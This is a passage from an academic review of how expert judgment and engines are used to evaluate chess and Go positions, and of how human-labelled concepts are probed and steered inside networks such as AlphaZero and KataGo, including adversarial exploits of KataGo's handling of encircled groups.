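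This result is compatible with the earlier evidence that extra time improves players' moves, because players may spend longer on harder positions. Suppose a player finds the best move in 70% of easy positions after one minute, and in 40% of hard positions after five. The slow moves are less often the best, but the extra time still helped if the player would have found only 25% of the hard ones after one minute. Sunde and colleagues also suggest that players think longer about positions they find difficult.

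The study suggests that a master who takes much longer than usual over a move is more likely to get it wrong, even when the engine's measures of difficulty are the same. The same may be true of positional judgments, but Sunde and colleagues measured only moves. A researcher could test this by timing masters as they judge whether a bishop is bad, then checking whether they change their slow answers more often than their quick ones when they see the position again.

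### Errors by the engine

All these comparisons treat the engine as right, or at least as much closer to right than the players. This is reasonable, since Stockfish's developers say it is stronger than any human even on old hardware. But exact solutions show that engines still make mistakes.

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on endgame puzzles. In these puzzles most of the board is settled and only small separate areas remain, so they could use an exact solver, which works out the value of each area and then combines the values. In the original puzzles White moves first and wins by half a point if White makes no mistake.

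KataGo's stronger network chose a correct move in 58% of the 22 original puzzles without looking ahead, and in 74% after a small search. With a small search, it was correct in 98% of positions taken from later in perfectly played endgames, where more than one move often wins. Husna and Müller then had KataGo play such positions out against the solver, and it kept the win in 90.8% of the games. It won every game from another, easier set.

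The figures of 98% and 90.8% are consistent because winning requires a series of correct moves. A program with a 99% chance of getting each of ten critical moves right will keep the win only about 90% of the time.

Longer searches didn't always help KataGo. In one puzzle, it found a winning move after a modest search, then switched to a losing one after a deeper search. In another, it never settled on the only winning move, even after examining more than 200,000 positions. Researchers therefore can't assume an evaluation is correct just because it stays the same as the engine searches further.

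Two engines can share a mistake, just as two masters can. Park checked the 1,661 chess positions with a second engine, which also rated all but one of them as roughly level. The result is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of Stockfish, but both engines could still be wrong. Husna and Müller describe how experts in awari, a simpler board game, had assumed that the two leading programs were almost perfect. When researchers solved the game, the programs turned out to have chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

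KataGo's errors in these puzzles matter little for most positional judgments, because the puzzles are unusually difficult and the margin is half a point. If a master thinks Black is 15 points behind, a half-point error by the engine won't change who is ahead. No solver can handle an opening, so nobody can run the same check there. Husna and Müller's results show that the engine errs in positions where its answers can be checked, but not how often it errs in others.

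### Groups that go in a circle

Go programs have also made large, obvious mistakes. Husna and Müller cite work by Wang and colleagues, who trained an opponent to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. The opponent won more than 97% of its games even when KataGo searched ahead.

The best-known of these weaknesses involves encircling groups. The opponent lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, then surrounds the ring KataGo has formed. The ring is now in danger of capture, but KataGo treats it as safe until it is too late to save. A reasonably experienced human can see the danger by counting the empty points next to each group. Amateurs have learned the trick and used it to beat strong programs.

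KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training, which helped against the attacks already known. But in 2024, researchers trained new opponents that could still beat the retrained versions. Those tests are two years old and don't show how the newest networks would do. For now, when a large group forms a ring, it seems wise to have a strong player read out the capture rather than rely on a program's evaluation alone.

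This weakness matters because the positions are rare in normal play. A program can be far better than professionals on average and still be worse than an amateur on a type of position that was rare in its training. When an engine and a group of masters disagree, the engine is usually right, but the masters' reasons are worth examining if the position is unusual. If they can show a forced capture on the board, they have proved the engine wrong.

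### What each reference can settle

An exact solution settles a position's result. Without one, how far to trust an engine over a master depends on the size of their disagreement. If a master prefers Black and the engine gives White a 90% chance of winning, the master is very probably wrong. If the engine rates the master's move one percentage point below its own, the engine could be wrong, and the difference may not affect a game between people. Testing claims about which side people find easier to play requires results from human games, preferably ones in which the players did not choose the position.

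An engine can check only some of the facts that players rely on when they use a word such as "thick". KataGo, for instance, learned to predict which player will own each point at the end of the game. If it predicts that the opponent will capture a wall, a player who called the wall thick because it looked safe has reason to reconsider, unless the stones form one of the rings that programs misjudge.

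Go players may not call a wall thick even if KataGo predicts that it will survive, for instance because it has more stones than it needs. A researcher could count every wall with more than, say, a 95% chance of survival as thick, but could only check that cut-off by asking Go players.

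## Expert judgment as labels for concepts inside networks

Researchers need labelled examples of a concept before they can look for it in a network. McGrath and colleagues used up to 100,000 labelled positions for each concept they looked for in AlphaZero. This was far more than masters could judge, so they had programs compute the labels. Other researchers have taken labels from written comments, puzzle collections or AlphaZero's own search. The source of the labels affects what a high or low score means.

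### Labels computed by a program

McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. For example, one function gives 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Many of the functions came from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine, whose programmers wrote separate formulas for material, mobility, king safety, threats and other features. The researchers wrote another 116, mostly for specific features such as pins, forks and details of the pawn structure.

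They took positions from 100,000 games in a database of human play and recorded the network's activity on each one. AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers, and the activity of each layer consists of 16,384 numbers. The probe was a linear regression, which predicts the label by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results:

predicted label = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

Here z₁ to z₁₆₃₈₄ are the layer's activity on one position. The weights w and the constant b are the same for every position, and the regression chooses them to make this quantity as small as possible:

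average of (predicted label − actual label)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₁₆₃₈₄|)

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which leaves most of them at zero, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Without this penalty, a probe with so many weights could fit accidental features of the training positions. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues used a version that predicts a probability.

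The researchers scored each probe on positions it hadn't trained on. For numerical labels the score was r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always predicting the average. They also ran the regression on the raw input, on an untrained network and with random labels, to check that a good score depended on what AlphaZero had learned.

After 64,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps, the probe's r² for Stockfish's total score was above 0.75 by the tenth layer. AlphaZero had never seen a human game or Stockfish's formulas, so this is strong evidence that it had learned information that overlaps with human chess knowledge.

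The probes failed on some concepts, including one close to the bad bishop. The score for the number of pawns on the same colour as a bishop was low even at its peak. AlphaZero may have no use for this count, just as masters care more about whether the pawns block the bishop. But the low score could also be due to the probe rather than the network. McGrath and colleagues note that low-scoring concepts disproportionately involve pawns, and suggest that the penalty on weights may be responsible. There are usually more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece, so a probe may need many weights to track them.

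### A programmer's version of expert opinion

Stockfish's programmers had to decide what counts as a threat and how many points each kind deserves. Their formula is a kind of expert opinion applied automatically to every position, so nobody judged these positions one by one. It is perfectly reliable, because it always gives the same position the same score, but that doesn't make the score valid. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of ground truth was arbitrary. Another engine, or another version of Stockfish, would have given different labels, and no grandmaster judges positions exactly as the formula does.

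A probe may match such a formula poorly because the formula is flawed. The probes for Stockfish's threats score did fairly badly, either because AlphaZero didn't represent the threats or because it valued them differently. Probes for specific threats, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen, did well, which suggests that AlphaZero did represent them. McGrath and colleagues found that as AlphaZero grew stronger, its representation first became more correlated with Stockfish's threats score and then less so. This would happen if AlphaZero came to assess threats better than the formula does, but also if it began to store the same information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

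The largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score are easier to explain. McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of test positions where these errors were largest. In the 12 of these where the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, White could capture Black's queen. Many were halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula can leave out the coming capture because the engine searches through exchanges before applying it. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture. A master would surely notice that the queen could be taken, so the probe's predictions in these positions were probably closer to a master's judgment than the Stockfish scores used as labels.

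### A former world champion's reading

McGrath and colleagues also had their co-author Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, study AlphaZero's play. He read 100 games from each of three pairings between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, and gave his opinion before seeing the other results.

Kramnik thought that the version trained for 16,000 steps had only a crude sense of what pieces are worth, while the version at 32,000 had a solid one. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in understanding king safety, and that by 128,000 steps AlphaZero judged much better which attacks would succeed. His account fits a separate regression that predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from Stockfish's concepts, in which material became important from about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000.

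Kramnik's reading supplied no labels. It is useful because it describes how AlphaZero played, whereas a probe shows only what information the network contains. If a probe detects king safety and a grandmaster independently notices that the network has started to defend its king better, the network is more likely to be using that information. But Kramnik was the only reader, so we don't know how far another grandmaster would have agreed.

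Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactical skills before positional ones. To test this, McGrath and colleagues had successive versions play each other from ten tactical and ten positional openings that Kramnik had selected. From 32,000 to 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 rating points in the tactical openings and 343 in the positional ones. From 64,000 to 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123 points.

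This weakly supports Kramnik's claim. If positional skill came later, it should have caught up in the later period, but the tactical gain was still larger. The positional openings also produced many more draws (58% against 34% in the later period), which tends to make differences in strength look smaller.

### Definitions, comments and one author's judgment

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023), Pálsson and Björnsson studied how Stockfish's evaluation depends on features such as material, passed pawns and king safety. Spinnato's *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* describes these features as manually defined and reports that Pálsson and Björnsson compared Stockfish's classical evaluation with its neural network. In this study too, people supplied definitions instead of judging individual positions.

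*Understanding game-playing agents with natural language annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) took its Go concepts from written comments on games. Comments record how players use their own terms, which a formula can't do. However, people comment on what they find interesting, so someone who doesn't mention thickness may have seen none or may have thought it too obvious to mention. A label based on whether a word appears in a comment is therefore a better guide to what players talk about than to what is on the board. Lomasov and colleagues, by contrast, had experts label chess positions directly.

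Spinnato's own study estimates how much each piece contributes to an engine's evaluation by removing pieces in many combinations and averaging the changes. One example, an ending between grandmasters, includes a "bad bishop", meaning one hemmed in by its own pawns. This bishop contributed only 0.27 to White's winning chances, while Black's knight contributed 0.40 to Black's. Spinnato considers this correct, but nobody else judged the result.

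The method is also poorly suited to the concept of a bad bishop. Many of the boards it averages lack the pawns that block the bishop, so they show what the bishop would be worth if it weren't bad. Spinnato warns that a piece's figure reflects many possible boards, not just the current one.

### Different labels, different scores

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and players lack. They first tested their method on concepts that people already had. Their earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes these tests in detail.

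Their method represents a concept as a vector v, which is a list of weights like the one in McGrath and colleagues' probe. Multiplying the weights by the network's activity z and adding up the results gives a concept score, v·z. An example with the concept should score at least as high as one without it:

v·z(with) ≥ v·z(without)

Of all the vectors that meet this condition on the training examples, the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size. Schut and colleagues then counted how often the condition held on new examples. For a single pair of positions, a random vector would satisfy it about half the time. These are the results for the last main layer they tested:

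| Concepts | Source of the labels | Condition held |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces, such as "has a bishop" | The board itself, with the piece present or removed | 99% |
| Strategic themes, such as knight outposts | A puzzle collection, plus AlphaZero's search | 92% |
| Stockfish concepts, such as mobility | Stockfish 8's formulas | 76% |

The three tests measured different things, so their results don't show that AlphaZero understands pieces best, strategic themes nearly as well and Stockfish's concepts least.

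For the piece concepts, Schut and colleagues took 100 positions with the piece and made a copy of each without it. The test was easy because the two positions in a pair were otherwise identical, and it may not have isolated the concept. If each position was compared only with its own copy, as their formula suggests, a vector that measured total material would pass the test for every kind of piece.

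The strategic themes came from the Strategic Test Suite, which has 100 puzzles for each theme. Schut and colleagues used 14 of its 15 themes. They had AlphaZero search each position, then compared the line it chose with one it rated clearly worse. People had chosen the themes and positions, but AlphaZero's search determined which line was the positive example. A vector that measured only how good the player's position was might therefore do well on all 14 themes. The 92% is also uncertain, because the scores for individual themes average nearly 99%, and Schut and colleagues give two different accounts of how they divided the data.

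For each Stockfish concept, Schut and colleagues counted the 5% of positions with the highest scores as having the concept and the rest as lacking it. A position just below the cut-off therefore counted as having no mobility, even though it had almost as much as one just above. They also paired the positions at random, so the two positions in a pair could come from different openings and stages of the game.

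The 76% is an average over 96 Stockfish scores. For features that Stockfish scores separately for White and Black, the condition held 84% of the time for the one-sided scores but only 66% for the difference between the two sides. (These averages are not in the paper.) A position where White's pieces are very mobile may just be an open one, which a vector could detect without comparing the two sides. Detecting the difference requires that comparison.

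Some of the labels may not have described any concept. The six endgame scores for space and queens (White's, Black's and the difference for each) had exactly the same results as one another at all four layers tested, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. One explanation is that Stockfish gives these features the same value in every endgame, so any division into "has the concept" and "lacks it" was arbitrary. Leaving out these six scores would raise the average from 76% to 79%.

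In another strange result, the condition for one version of White's king safety held 0% of the time at this layer but 100% at the other three. Reversing all the signs of a vector that is always wrong makes it always right, so this result can't mean that the layer lacked the information.

AlphaZero may represent some of Stockfish's concepts poorly, but the gap between 99% and 76% can't show this, because the labels and tests also differed. A fairer comparison would use the same kind of pairs for every concept, with each pair differing only in the feature being tested.

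### Grandmasters tested against AlphaZero

To look for concepts without using human labels, Schut and colleagues chose positions where the final version of AlphaZero and a slightly weaker one preferred different moves. They derived candidate concept vectors from the lines AlphaZero preferred and rejected, then tested whether an earlier version of the network could learn each concept from examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the rest because those vectors were not consistently easier to reconstruct from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games.

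They then tested whether people could learn the remaining concepts. The four participants, Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, were all grandmasters rated between 2600 and 2800. Each spent two hours choosing moves in a set of puzzles, then had an hour to study AlphaZero's solutions and two hours for new puzzles based on the same concepts. AlphaZero's moves were the standard for correct answers.

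Schut and colleagues report percentages, but since each stage had four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, the number of correct answers can be worked out:

| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In total, correct answers rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52, though the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. Chance probably wouldn't produce a rise this large if the answers were independent, but they weren't, because the same four people gave all of them and puzzles about the same concept resemble each other.

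A bigger problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group. They acknowledge that difficulty could vary, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. After seeing a dozen solutions, many of them quiet manoeuvres, the grandmasters may also have looked harder for quiet moves without learning any particular concept. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. Schut and colleagues did make a similar comparison when they taught the earlier version of the network. It learned more from examples of the concept than from random positions, but there is no such evidence for the grandmasters.

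The scoring may also have hidden some of what the players understood. In the final stage, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as a wrong answer. Schut and colleagues call this "overthinking" and suggest that the players fell back on familiar strategies. The players might also have had good reasons to reject AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues didn't require it to be much better than the alternatives, so some of the "wrong" answers may have been nearly as good.

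In one puzzle, the position was drawn and AlphaZero chose a pawn move that forced the draw at once. The grandmaster agreed that the position was a draw but called the move "practically definitely a wrong move", because other moves kept some winning chances at no risk. AlphaZero's training did not reward choosing a draw that was harder for the opponent to hold. A player who chose one of those other moves would have failed the puzzle without misjudging the position.

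The results are therefore some evidence that strong players can learn to predict AlphaZero's choices. They can't show how often the grandmasters misjudged positions, and they are weak evidence that the players learned the specific concepts.

### The case for expert labels

Players have the best claim to decide what their terms mean. A researcher who asks whether a network has the Go concept of thickness therefore needs players to label positions, because a formula would replace their judgment with a programmer's.

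Expert labels can also be consistent enough to learn from, as Možina and colleagues' rules for the bad bishop showed. If a probe correctly predicts expert labels for new positions, that is further evidence that the experts were responding to something on the board.

A researcher may not need many labels. Schut and colleagues' method often came close to its full accuracy with 10 examples for the piece concepts and 10 or 25 for the strategic themes. Masters could judge that many positions slowly, discuss them and write down their reasons. These were easy tests, though, and a concept with disputed borderline cases would probably need more examples.

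Supporters of expert labels can also accept that some labels are wrong. Random errors limit how high a probe can score, but they don't help it find a concept that isn't there. If a probe does well on new positions despite such errors, it has probably found something real, even if the researcher can't yet say exactly what it is.

### The case against

However, the probe may not have found the concept itself. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can't distinguish a concept, such as a bad bishop, from something that reliably occurs with it, such as the number of pawns on the bishop's colour. Testing on new positions doesn't help if the two still occur together in those positions.

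Ramaswamy and colleagues, cited by Schut and colleagues, also found that different sets of examples can lead to inconsistent conclusions about a network. For instance, a researcher who collects examples of bad bishops only from the French Defence may end up with a probe that detects the opening rather than the bad bishop.

A low score is just as ambiguous. Critics can point to the queen captures that Stockfish's formula ignored, and human labels can have similar gaps. For example, AlphaZero might correctly represent that a pawn advance is about to free a bishop, while the annotators overlook the advance and call the bishop bad. More accurate representations of such positions would then lower the network's agreement with the labels.

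The broadest objection to expert labels is that they limit the search to concepts players already have. Some of what AlphaZero learned may correspond to no human term. Schut and colleagues counted the independent directions of activity in the network's last main layer and found 8,269 for positions from AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for an equal number of positions from human games. They treat the difference as a rough sign that AlphaZero's games contain additional concepts, but it is a very rough one, because unfamiliar positions could produce more varied activity without involving any new idea.

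The grandmasters' reactions also suggest that some of the concepts were new to them. One described a bishop move in AlphaZero's analysis as "something new", and a player called another idea "not natural". But Schut and colleagues point out that a surprising move can come from combining familiar ideas. They also say that the concepts they found are hard to name without oversimplifying.

Schut and colleagues tried to work out what one of the new concepts meant by looking for statistical links between its vector and the vectors for concepts that people had already labelled. They found, for example, a link to gaining space. However, 29% of all possible links between concepts were present, so a link to any one human concept is weak evidence of what the new concept means. The attempt also shows that researchers may still need human labels to describe a concept they found without them.

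The two sides disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Expert labels are suitable for testing whether AlphaZero represents the players' concept of a bad bishop. But a researcher who wants to find out what AlphaZero has learned about bishops could miss most of it by looking only for concepts that players have named.

### Several annotators and contrast pairs

Independent annotators can help show whether a probe has learned a shared concept or one person's habits. Suppose two masters give the same label to 85% of bishops, and a researcher trains a probe only on the first master's labels. If the probe matches the first master on 93% of new positions but the second on only 82%, it has probably picked up some of the first master's habits. If it matches both on about 88%, it is more likely tracking what they have in common. This comparison can't reveal a shortcut that both masters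 use.

Contrast pairs can help test whether a probe has learned a concept or only a feature that correlates with it. Each pair consists of two positions that are as similar as possible, except that the concept applies to only one of them. In Guid's example of a black bishop on c8, moving Black's pawns from e6 and d5 to g6 and h7 frees the bishop but leaves the same number of pawns on squares of its colour. A probe that counts those pawns will give both positions the same score, whereas one that tracks whether the pawns block the bishop should give different scores.

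Masters should label both positions without knowing which is the original, because the change might affect the bishop in a way the researcher didn't expect. Moving pawns also changes other things, such as the king's shelter, so the set should include pairs with equally large changes that leave the bishop bad. If the probe's score falls just as much for these pairs, the probe is responding to something other than the bishop.

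Sometimes a researcher can't change one feature without changing another. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king. The queen can't move out of danger without exposing the king to check, so removing one threat creates another. Contrast pairs work best for features that can vary on their own, and positional features such as a blocked bishop may be easier to isolate than immediate threats.

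### Changing the network's activity

To find out whether the network uses the information that a probe detects, a researcher can alter the activity directly and see whether the choice of move changes. Schut and colleagues did this by mixing some of the concept vector v into the network's activity z:

new activity = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖ / ‖v‖)v

Here α sets how much of the original activity to replace, ‖z‖ / ‖v‖ rescales the vector to the same length as the activity, and β adjusts its strength. They applied this to the strategic puzzles and checked how often AlphaZero's network, without any search, chose one of the collection's listed solutions.

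Adding a theme's vector could improve the network's performance on that theme's puzzles. The vectors that scored best on held-out examples improved it most, which suggests that these scores measured something relevant to play.

Schut and colleagues don't report whether a vector from a different theme would have helped as much. Their vectors came from comparing good lines with bad ones, so a vector might push the network towards good moves in general, which could improve the results for every theme. If the vector for knight outposts helped with knight outposts but not with open files, that would be much better evidence that it represented knight outposts.

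The size of the intervention also matters. When Schut and colleagues tried different strengths on two sets of puzzles, the result in one layer fell from 59.4 at the best setting to 40.3 at the strongest. McGrath and colleagues had warned that interventions might push a network into states it never normally reaches, where its later calculations make little sense. A change in play is therefore informative only if the concept predicts it and random vectors of the same size don't produce it.

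Strengthening the "bad bishop" concept should make the network more likely to exchange the bishop or advance the pawns that block it. The researcher should write down these predictions before looking at any moves, preferably with help from masters who didn't supply the labels. If the network instead keeps the bishop and starts attacking the enemy king, the vector affects its play, but "bad bishop" is the wrong name for it.
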